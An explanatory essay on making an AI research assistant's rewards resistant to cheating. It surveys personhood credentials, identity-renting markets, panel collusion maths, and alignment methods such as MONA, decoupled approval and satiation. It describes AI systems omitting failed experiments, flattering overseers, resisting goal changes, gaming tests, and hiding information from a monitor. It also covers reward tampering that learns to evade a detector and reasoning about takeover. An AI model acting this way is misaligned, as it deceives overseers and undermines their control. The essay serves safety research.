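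If the institute can revoke a credit, a trick stops benefiting the assistant as soon as somebody discovers it. A trial cancellation would show how long the change takes to reach every database. But the assistant can then never fully rely on a credit, even one it earned honestly. Revocation can also be abused, since anybody who can cancel votes can keep only the ones they like.

Using many independent suppliers makes a seizure harder, because the assistant has to take control of more than one person or office. It also costs more, and the suppliers take longer to agree. Ten offices that all rely on one database are effectively one supplier. The institute can test for this kind of dependence by giving every supplier the same planted fakes and seeing whether they make the same mistakes.

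Finally, the assistant should not be able to increase the supply of votes. If the institute holds 100 votes a year, the assistant can't get more by splitting its work into thinner reports. The institute can test this by flooding the office with requests and seeing whether anyone schedules extra meetings. The cap means some good reports will go unrewarded once the year's votes run out, and it doesn't stop members from approving reports more easily.

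### How a personhood credential works

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a way to provide several of these properties online. A personhood credential certifies that its holder is a real person who hasn't already received one from the same issuer. It works like this:

1. A woman applies to an issuer, such as a government office that offers a credential to everyone with a tax number. The office checks that she is real and hasn't applied before. Its evidence has to depend on something that happened offline, such as the appointment at which she got her passport.
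2. The office puts the credential on her phone and keeps as little information about her as it can.
3. When a website asks whether she is a person, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the site that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
4. Her phone can also give the site a pseudonym that it uses nowhere else. The site can then limit her to one account and keep her out if she breaks its rules. Other sites see different pseudonyms, so they can't connect her activity even if they share records with the issuer.
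5. The credential expires, or she proves again from time to time that she still controls it, which limits the damage from theft or sale.

Adler and colleagues rely on AI being unable to pass for a person face to face or to break good cryptography. That is a sound basis for keeping out an AI that acts alone, but it doesn't help if the AI has a human accomplice or if an official issues false credentials.

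With several credential issuers, no single office can shut a person out of online life. But each issuer limits only its own credentials, so a person who enrols with five issuers can hold five credentials. This may not matter much on a forum, since five accounts are far fewer than a thousand. In a town vote it would give that person five ballots, so the institute should accept credentials from only one issuer or use the electoral roll.

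Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, works out how a limit could be enforced with the digital identity wallets that European Union countries must offer by December 2026. An issuer checks a person's wallet and signs up to k tokens for a fixed period, without seeing the tokens themselves. She spends one token to open a session at a website. If the site accepts several issuers, the number of visitors she can pretend to be there is at most

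N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ,

where each k is one issuer's limit. With three issuers and 20 tokens from each, she could appear as 60 visitors. Porcelli acknowledges that the design doesn't yet guarantee even that. Today's wallets let people delete a pseudonym and create another, so each new pseudonym brings another k tokens. A dishonest issuer could also sign tokens for machines until the sites stopped trusting it.

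Porcelli's design allows people to let software browse for them, and it can't distinguish a token someone lent to their own program from one they rented to a stranger. This may be acceptable for a newspaper that only wants to limit automated traffic, but the institute is paying for judgment, which neither program supplies. A credential shows only that a person exists, not that the person read the report, understood it or felt free to reject it.

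### When real people rent out their identities

Idena, a blockchain network launched in 2019, shows what can happen even when identity checks work. Every one to three weeks, its members proved they were human by all solving six picture puzzles at the same time, within two minutes. In return they received tokens and a say in running the network. *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a 2020 review by Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, judged that Idena successfully proved personhood. Idena had verified 4,012 identities by then.

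*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes how Idena tried to stop people from selling their accounts. It locked away 20% of each member's rewards, and withdrawing that money destroyed the account. A seller could take a buyer's payment and then withdraw the locked money, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers. This discouraged sales, but operators instead paid people to solve the puzzles and kept the secret keys to their accounts.

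By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts and about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts. The rewards were worth only $2 to $14 per account each round, but that was enough to recruit people in poorer countries. Two large operators openly confirmed that they paid participants.

The study infers part of this from missing evidence, such as the lack of complaints from people who supposedly handed over their keys willingly. The finding is fairly convincing because Nikulin, who founded Idena, and Berman both hold its tokens and would be more likely to play the problem down than exaggerate it.

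Idena limited the damage by counting all the accounts that formally joined a pool as a single voter on changes to the network's rules. Independent accounts made up about 27% of the total but had about 89% of the votes, so they could still change the system. The institute could likewise count a group of members with the same employer as one voice, but only if it knew about the connection.

### How World has fared

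World, formerly Worldcoin, is the best-known attempt to do this on a global scale. Its developer is Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. According to World's description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, a device called the Orb photographs a person's eyes and face and turns the iris pattern into a code. The system checks that the code is new. The Orb then sends the encrypted images to the person's phone and deletes its own copy.

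By mid-2026 World had enrolled 18 million people in 160 countries, according to Biometric Update's *Tools for Humanity hired two law firms to probe bribery*. That is a lot for a system of this kind, but only about 0.2% of the world's population.

In 2023, a Chinese outlet reported that people were offering iris scans from Cambodia on a black market for less than $30. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* noted that the report didn't establish whether the scans were genuine or had worked. The company acknowledged several hundred cases of fraud. It said the main problem was people selling World IDs they had already verified, according to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges*. Nobody seems to have published an independent count like the one for Idena, so the scale of the trade is unknown.

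Regulators have mostly objected to how World collected its data and whether people consented freely:

- Spain ordered World to stop scanning in March 2024, and Bavaria's data protection authority later found that it had broken European privacy law. According to El HuffPost's *Worldcoin, el proyecto de Sam Altman que pagaba por escanear tu iris* (2026), World halted its Spanish operations again in 2026 while it looked for a lawful way to continue.
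- Kenya's regulator found that giving people cryptocurrency for enrolling broke the rule that they must hand over such data voluntarily. It has since confirmed that the company deleted the data, as Biometric Update's *World's iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another* reported.
- Thai authorities ordered World's local representative in November 2025 to stop scanning and delete the data of 1.2 million people.
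- Colombia closed World's operations there for good. According to ENTER.CO's *SIC confirma el cierre de World Foundation en Colombia*, the companies argued that an encrypted iris code, split between several systems, was no longer personal data. The regulator disagreed, because the system could still identify the person.

In their decisions, the Kenyan and Colombian regulators both worried that money had distorted people's consent to enrol in a system meant to prove that real people were taking part. The institute could have the same problem if it paid poor residents generously to enrol as voters.

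World launched in Italy, and in July 2026 its foundation raised $52 million to expand on services such as Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). But it has laid off staff and plans to shrink in most of its markets. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* describes a turn towards business customers, who would pay to check that a user is human.

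Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reported that in October World announced tools for banks that include checks on AI agents. Its AgentKit software lets an agent show that it acts for a verified person. A bank may want that proof when an agent tries to make a payment, but a patient panel needs the member herself, not an agent acting for her.

### Provenance for files

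Content-provenance standards help verify files, roughly as credentials help verify people. A camera that follows the C2PA standard, for example, signs each photograph so that others can check whether anyone has altered it. This could help the institute detect altered pictures of laboratory equipment or handwritten notes. But a signed photograph of a handwritten diary page doesn't show who composed the words. Adler and colleagues add that many fake accounts can together mislead people by sharing only genuine human posts. Checking the posts one by one would not reveal the deception.

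### How large a panel has to be

Even a good credential can't keep every corrupt person out of the pool, so the institute has to ask what happens when some get in. Suppose 30% of a large pool will approve anything the assistant submits. If the institute draws n people at random, the chance that they form a majority is the sum of

C(n, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(n − k)

over every k greater than n/2. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. For a panel of five, three, four or five corrupted members have chances of 13.2%, 2.8% and 0.2%, which add up to about 16%. A panel of 15 has a corrupted majority only about 5% of the time.

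That calculation is too optimistic because corrupted members don't need a majority if some honest members make mistakes. Suppose each honest member has a 20% chance of approving a particular bad report. An honest panel of nine would approve it about 2% of the time. If 30% of the pool is corrupted, each member drawn has a 44% chance of approving it, and the panel approves it about 36% of the time.

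The larger problem is that the calculation assumes the assistant must persuade each member separately. If the assistant finds an argument that persuades everyone, drawing more people doesn't help. The last column below assumes a 10% chance that it has found one.

| Members on the panel | Chance of a corrupted majority | Chance when one argument may persuade everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 25% |
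| 9 | 10% | 19% |
| 15 | 5% | 15% |
| 25 | 2% | 12% |
| 101 | Under 0.01% | 10% |

Increasing the panel from 25 members to 101 almost eliminates the first risk but hardly changes the second. In the extreme case, the 30% is the chance that one argument works on every member, rather than the share of members it works on. The assistant then wins 30% of the time against a panel of any size.

Members can fail together even when no single argument has persuaded them all. Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that people with the same interests and biases can behave as though they were colluding, even if they have never met. For example, nine different patients may all make the same mistake because they get their medical news from the same website.

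The institute can test for this by planting 50 fakes. If each member independently misses 30% of them, the chance that all nine miss a given fake is 0.3⁹, or about 1 in 50,000. If even one fake fools all nine, that is a strong sign that their mistakes are connected, though the fake might just be unusually good.

The institute could get more independence by having a second panel vote from the laboratory records alone, so that the report's arguments can't persuade it. It could also pay somebody to argue against each report. Either step would probably help more than adding ten members who all read the same text, although neither would reveal an experiment that the assistant avoided running.

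### Properties that conflict

Anonymity protects members from pressure, since the assistant can't punish or win over a critic it can't identify. But if nobody can connect a vote to a voter, an auditor will struggle to prove that it was forged. British elections use a compromise in which each ballot paper has a number that officials can match to the voter if a court orders it. The institute could similarly have an outside body hold the list of members' names and open it only during an investigation. To identify its critics, the assistant would then have to gain control of that body too, or guess how members had voted from what they said.

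Strict limits on supply prevent inflation but make cornering easier. If the same nine people vote all year, the assistant needs to win over only five of them. The institute can keep the number of votes fixed while widening the group that casts them. If it draws a new nine from 500 eligible patients for every meeting, the assistant would need to win over 251 of the 500 to have a likely majority at any meeting. But recruiting 500 patients is harder than recruiting nine, and the institute may relax its standards to find them.

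Revocation conflicts with the limit of one unit per person. Members who lose their keys need replacements, but Adler and colleagues note that an issuer may lose track of how many credentials each person holds if it replaces them too easily. Revocation can also be abused. In Porcelli's design, a government can stop a person from getting new tokens by withdrawing her identity, but the tokens she already holds work until they expire. The institute could use the same delay to prevent anyone from removing a critic from the panel the night before a vote.

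None of the eight properties fully protects against manipulation. In the table, "backfires" means the property can make that kind of cheating easier.

| Property | Manipulating | Counterfeiting | Seizing | Inflating | Cornering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable to a particular person | Backfires if the assistant can see who voted against it | Strong | Weak: exposes a takeover but doesn't stop it | Some: exposes duplicates | Some: shows who holds a large share |
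| One person, one unit | None | Some: keeps out invented people | None | Strong against extra identities, none against lower standards | Some: more people to win over |
| Not transferable | None | None | None | None | Strong against sale, weak against renting |
| Given freshly in answer to something unpredictable | Weak: less time to coach members | Strong against old answers, weaker against live fakes | None | None | None |
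| Cheap to check and expensive to forge | None | Strong | None | Some: keeps forged units out | None |
| Revocable | Some: cancels votes won by deception | Some: cancels fakes that somebody finds | Backfires if the assistant controls cancellation | Some: removes surplus units | Backfires if one party can cancel its rivals' votes |
| Many independent suppliers | Some: fails if one argument persuades them all | Some: others can contradict a fake | Strong | Backfires if some have low standards | Strong |
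| Supply not expandable by the AI | None | None | None | Strong on numbers, none on standards | Backfires if few people control the supply |

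## Changing how the AI is paid so that it gains little by cheating

Even if every credit is traceable and revocable, and nobody can buy or sell one, a vote won by deception still earns the assistant as much as an honest one until somebody discovers the deception. The institute could also change the rule that turns people's judgments into rewards, so that a trick earns little even when it works.

### Scoring plans by today's rule

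An ordinary reward-maximising agent judges a plan by the reward it will receive once the plan has worked. If the plan includes rewriting the reward rule, the agent scores the plan using the new rule. In current-reward-function optimisation, the agent instead predicts each plan's outcome and scores it using the rule it has now. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this remedy in 2007 for programs that can edit their own code, and Everitt and colleagues analyse it.

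An ordinary agent at time k maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over later times t, where S_t is the state of the world and Θ_t is the reward rule in force at time t. The redesigned agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), so it judges every later state by the rule in force at time k.

Suppose the assistant expects to win 60% of its next ten votes, which would earn it 6 credits. It could instead use the time for one report to change the accounts program so that it pays double. An ordinary agent expects 9 × 0.6 × 2 = 10.8 credits from this plan. The redesigned agent values the plan by today's rule, at 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 credits, which is less than 6, so it leaves the program alone.

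An agent that foresees people changing the rule has a reason to stop them, because afterwards it will pursue something else. In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, such an agent doesn't touch the reward numbers, but it walks around the user who would correct them and goes on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative agent that plans as though it will always have its present goal. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, who stands on its direct route, so the user corrects the reward numbers and the agent collects diamonds.

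At the institute, an assistant that foresaw next year's switch from cancer to malaria would have a reason to obstruct the director. One that ignored the switch wouldn't resist, but it might sign a three-year lease on equipment that only cancer research needs. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between them depends on whether it matters more to protect the rule from accidents or to let people change it. The institute wants to stay free to change the rule, so it should accept the risk of a wasted lease.

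The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the agent's goal affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This assumption can fail if others can see the goal, because an AI might then rewrite its goal to convince a trading partner that it will cooperate.

The institute's larger problem is that today's rule counts votes regardless of how the assistant won them, so a plan to leave out a failed experiment still scores well. To deal with false inputs, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding an agent according to its own beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped pictures of diamonds to its camera may still know where the real diamonds are, so it would earn nothing for the pictures. But the reward rule would have to measure those beliefs accurately, and the agent could gain from any errors.

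These are principles for designing agents, and Everitt and colleagues leave it to others to turn them into practical training methods. A language model trained by RLHF has no separate reward rule inside it that a developer could freeze.

### Asking people before the AI acts

A person's judgment can replace the formula. The researcher Paul Christiano developed this idea in the 2010s and called the result an approval-directed agent. The person judges each plan before the agent has had a chance to change her mind. Suppose the assistant considers leaving a failed experiment out of Friday's report. The panel would approve the report on Friday because it wouldn't know about the experiment, but it would reject the plan if it heard about it on Monday.

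Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, describes two difficulties that Abram Demski raised in 2018. One is that an assistant would consider too many plans for a person to review. At one plan a second, it would consider 28,800 in an eight-hour day, and a person who spent a minute on each would need 60 working days to review them all. Developers would have to train a model to rate plans in the person's place, and the assistant might then find plans that the model rates highly but that would appal the person.

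Demski also worries that the AI can do only what its judges understand. A patient who can't follow the chemistry can still tell whether a drug helped her, but she has no basis for choosing between two chemical reactions if the AI asks her in advance.

Christiano hoped that AI helpers could extend people's judgment far enough to solve both problems. Byrnes doubts that Christiano's methods would produce a very powerful AI, but wants to keep the idea behind them because people seem to do something similar. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could probably please Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it now, before being fooled, and the plan repels him.

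Byrnes attributes this to Approval Reward, a hypothetical part of the brain's reward system that makes us feel good when people we care about seem pleased with us. It also responds when we only imagine their reaction, so it can count against a deceptive plan before anyone has been fooled. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he contrasts it with pressing a reward button whenever a robot visibly follows the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want people to notice its obedience, rather than to take pride in being obedient.

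Nobody yet knows how to build Approval Reward into an AI. Byrnes says the details are unclear even in humans, and that AIs don't grow up with human bodies in a human society. Language models already show something like it, probably because they imitate people, but researchers disagree about whether it will last as models become more capable. Byrnes takes no side, since he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI.

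A commenter on his 2026 post asked what would correct the AI if the approval it imagined drifted from what was good. This is a serious objection for the institute, because an assistant with a mistaken picture of its panel could be sincerely proud of work the real members would reject. It would therefore still need their actual votes. Another commenter suggested that an AI might come to seek the approval of its own copies instead of people's.

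### Separating the AI's actions from its feedback

Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the AI's goal on what people would have said without its influence. Suppose an AI has to pursue whatever goal is written on a note in an envelope when it is opened an hour from now. The AI could forge the note. If it instead has to pursue the goal that people would have written had they never switched it on, forging the note gains it nothing, because a forgery doesn't change what they would have written.

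They tested this on the child seeking career advice, and defined the right career as the one the mother would name if the child went straight to her. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", an agent using this counterfactual method went directly to the money and scored 9.9. An ordinary agent first walked to the mother for an answer it could already predict, and scored 9.5.

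When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer. Scored by the mother's standard, it averaged 2.45, while the counterfactual agent averaged 5.0. The mother's answer counted as right only because the researchers had chosen it as the standard. An institute using this method would also have to decide whose uninfluenced opinion counts.

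The institute can't observe what its panel would have thought without the assistant. The nearest practical substitute is probably to have patients who have never used the assistant vote based on the laboratory records, and to award the assistant's credits according to their votes.

Decoupled approval aims for a similar benefit during training. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues had an agent choose two actions independently at each step. The agent carried out one and asked for feedback on the other, and it was trained only on that feedback.

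Suppose an agent is equally likely to work or to tamper. People score work at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score the system records. Ordinary training records 1 for work and 10 for tampering, so it reinforces tampering. Suppose instead that the action people are asked to score is chosen independently of the action the agent takes. On average, the agent is then tampering during half the questions about each action. The recorded scores average 1 + 5 = 6 for work and 0 + 5 = 5 for tampering, so work keeps the one-point lead it would have if tampering were impossible.

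Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The simulation stored feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |
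| Rewards that it could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was presumably accidental. With a different training algorithm, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%. A program trained on the true scores gave the approval, so the experiment doesn't show how well people could judge actions the agent hadn't taken.

The proof assumes that tampering shifts every score by the same amount. Flattery that puts the panel in a generous mood might raise all scores roughly equally, but an argument that failed experiments don't matter would raise approval only for reports that leave them out. Uesato and colleagues accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

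### Rewarding one step at a time

Most of the fall in tampering came from switching to approval, before decoupling was added. Approval already reflected an action's long-term effects, so the agent could learn from one step at a time. It still tampered when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples, but it didn't learn to seek them out.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply this idea to language models. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, even many steps later. MONA credits it only with

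r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on.

Under ordinary training, the assistant could learn to befriend a panel member in March because doing so makes her vote more favourably in June. MONA prevents this because the June vote doesn't reinforce anything the assistant did in March. The reward for its friendly messages depends only on how the overseer judged them at the time.

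Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks, giving both the same feedback at every step. The first two used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a gridworld.

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | To write easy tests that bad code could pass | To write code that scored lower on its own tests but better on hidden ones |
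| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten version | To hide the nationality in the tone of the summary | To decide about as well as possible without the nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | To block the camera, then push in two boxes | To push in one box |

The loan task is the most worrying for anyone who relies on monitoring. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to describe an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and the monitor rarely flagged this. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's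 barely changed.

The overseer has to base approval on a forecast of how an action will turn out. In another version of the loan task, the researchers stopped using the overseer's opinion of each summary and scored it by the result when a fixed copy of the model used the summary to make a decision. The model again learned to hide the nationality in its summaries, because the hidden signal improved the results. The institute would therefore lose much of the benefit if the panel waited to see how an experiment turned out before scoring the decision to run it.

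Relying on forecasts also means giving up some good ideas. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which experts at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated the move poorly, so it would have been hard to teach with MONA. An assistant trained this way might never learn to propose an experiment that would lead to a cure but looks pointless to everyone beforehand.

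MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. The assistant can still flatter the panel in the report it is writing now, or mislead whoever forecasts the value of its next experiment. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. The method doesn't remove long-term aims that a model has picked up elsewhere either, since it only stops this part of training from rewarding them.

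In January 2025 they advised developers to improve monitoring first and not to use MONA on the systems of the time, which they considered too weak and too low-stakes to make it worthwhile. The case for waiting looks weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though nobody has shown that MONA would have prevented the break-in.

### Giving the AI what is cheap to give

Instead of making cheating less rewarding, developers can make honesty pay nearly as much as a successful cheat. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes this for AIs whose unwanted desires cost little to satisfy, such as a desire for a high score. It gives a procedure for finding the right payment:

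1. Take a task like those the AI will do in practice, and decide what it gets if somebody catches it cheating, such as no payment.
2. Choose a satiation level, such as 0.99.
3. Offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, and a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. If it loses the gamble, it gets what a caught cheat would get.
4. Adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two.
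5. Repeat this on other tasks. Then make the payment every time, unless the AI is caught undermining its developers' control.

Suppose the AI values its favourite cheap outcome at 1 and getting caught at 0. If U is the satiation level and q is how likely it thinks the developers are to pay, cooperation is worth U × q. Cheating pays only if its chance of success, p, satisfies

p > U × q.

With U at 0.99 and q at 0.9, the AI gains by cheating only if its chance of success is above about 0.89. If it only half trusts the developers, so that q is 0.5, the threshold falls to about 0.5. An assistant that wins credits for 60% of its honest reports and trusts the institute completely would cheat if its chance of success were above 0.6.

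The proposal is meant to avoid a problem that the essay identifies in a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which developers repeatedly catch an AI cheating and train it not to. This training penalises only the cheating they catch, so it also favours cheating they can't see. After several rounds they see no misbehaviour and may conclude that the AI has become honest.

Uesato and colleagues saw something similar with their apple-collecting agent. They built a detector that caught every case of tampering by an agent it hadn't seen before, and used it to penalise a new agent during training. The new agent eventually learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. It ended up tampering in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it did so without the detector stopping it.

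A satisfied AI would have less reason to cheat, so developers would have less to punish. It might also be more willing to tell developers what it wants. The essay compares an unsatisfied AI to a hungry dog, which obeys a trainer who has food but is less useful when the trainer can't see it or when it is near a spilled bag of treats. Much of the safety research that people want from AIs is hard to check, so an AI doing that research would often be like the dog the trainer can't see.

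Satiation conflicts with the original purpose of the institute's credits. If the assistant gets 0.99 of a credit whatever the panel thinks, the panel has little left to redirect it with, and the institute would be relying on the assistant's other motives for good work. The institute's specification also forbids issuing credits without votes, so it would need to pay in some other token.

The method suits an AI that would be content with a number. If the assistant wants genuine approval, the institute can't promise it in advance, because the members might dislike the report.

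The essay is frank about other limits:

- Developers may not find out what the AI wants. It may expect them to disapprove of its answer, or doubt that they will pay. Some wants, such as having its weights stored permanently, also can't be tested with repeated offers.
- The AI may have ambitious goals as well. If it valued a takeover at 100 times its favourite cheap outcome, the threshold in the example would fall from 89% to 0.9%.
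- A far more capable AI may be nearly certain that it can take control. The essay doesn't expect satiation to restrain such an AI for long, and a weaker one might also try because it overestimated its chances.
- A satisfied AI may stop trying hard. Reviewers of the essay disagreed about this, some expecting no problem and others near-certain failure. Retraining might restore its effort, but could also make it harder to satisfy.

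Developers can at least measure the loss of effort before they use the method widely. It is harder to tell whether the AI still has ambitious wants once its easily satisfied ones are met. The essay warns that developers might explain away a serious warning sign as one more harmless want.

### When people change their minds

All of these rules need somebody's judgment to set the standard, but people's standards change. Suppose the panel favours a treatment in January and opposes it in June. Members may have learned that the treatment causes strokes, or the assistant may have talked them into an easier project. Tying the payment to the panel's January opinion would ignore what they learned about strokes, while letting it follow their June opinion would reward the assistant for changing their minds.

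*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes this problem. In the usual model, a person has one reward function, so the same event always gets the same score. In the paper, the score is R_θ(s, a, s′), where s is the situation, a is what the AI does, s′ is what follows, and θ stands for the person's preferences at the time. The same event can get different scores under different values of θ, and the AI can influence θ.

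The paper compares eight natural definitions of alignment for this setting. It finds that each may fail to prevent undesirable influence or would make the AI too cautious to be practical. That isn't a proof that no ninth definition could work, but the trade-offs look inherent in choosing any objective. The institute's simplest options show why:

| Standard that decides the payment | If members change their minds for a good reason | If the assistant lowers their standards |
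|---|---|---|
| The panel's view when the work began | Pays for work they no longer want | Pays nothing extra |
| The panel's view when it votes | Follows the change | Pays the assistant for causing it |
| Both views must be favourable | Stops paying for work they have turned against, but never pays for work they have come to want | Pays nothing extra |
| The view they would have had without the assistant | Follows the change only if it would have happened anyway | Pays nothing extra |

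The last rule fails if the assistant itself discovers that the treatment causes strokes. Members would never have known this without the assistant, so the rule still rewards research that they now have good reason to stop. Everitt and colleagues note this drawback of counterfactual rewards. They suggest combining such rewards with an agent that doesn't resist changes to how it learns its goal, so that people can switch methods if one causes trouble.

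MONA partly removes the assistant's incentive to change its overseer's standards, because she scores each step by the standard she holds at the time. If she changes her mind in June, her new standard applies to the next step but doesn't raise the assistant's score for anything it did in March. The assistant can still gain by changing her mind within a single step, so the steps have to be short.

Approval Reward might also make an AI more willing to accept correction. An AI that simply wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep that goal until it succeeds. Byrnes argues that people are less attached to their goals, because they mostly want to have whatever desires their friends and heroes would admire. An assistant like that could accept the switch to malaria if it thought the panel would admire it for switching. A panel with bad standards could also lead it to adopt bad goals.

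None of these designs can distinguish a good reason from a bad influence. Byrnes shows how the label depends on the speaker: "I was enculturated, you got indoctrinated, he got brainwashed." An assistant that has changed the panel's mind will probably call this education, and that description will sometimes be accurate.

The institute can measure the assistant's influence by randomly choosing half of 400 eligible patients to have access to it and keeping the rest away from it. Suppose that after six months 60% of those with access think reports no longer need a list of failed experiments, compared with 35% of the others. The assistant has then shifted opinion by about 25 points, give or take 10. To find out why, someone independent can show the second group the laboratory records and any new evidence behind the change. If support for dropping the list rises to about 60% in that group, the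 facts probably explain the shift. If it stays near 35%, the institute should keep the list and draw its next panel from the second group.
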